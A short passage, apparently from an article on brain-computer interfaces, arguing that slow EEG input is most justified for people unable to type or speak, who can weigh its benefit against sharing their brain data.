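EEG is easiest to justify for people who cannot easily press a key or speak, the group for whom Zhang and colleagues designed their image system. For them, a slow and imperfect signal may be worth half an hour of preparation, and they can decide for themselves whether the benefit justifies sharing their data.
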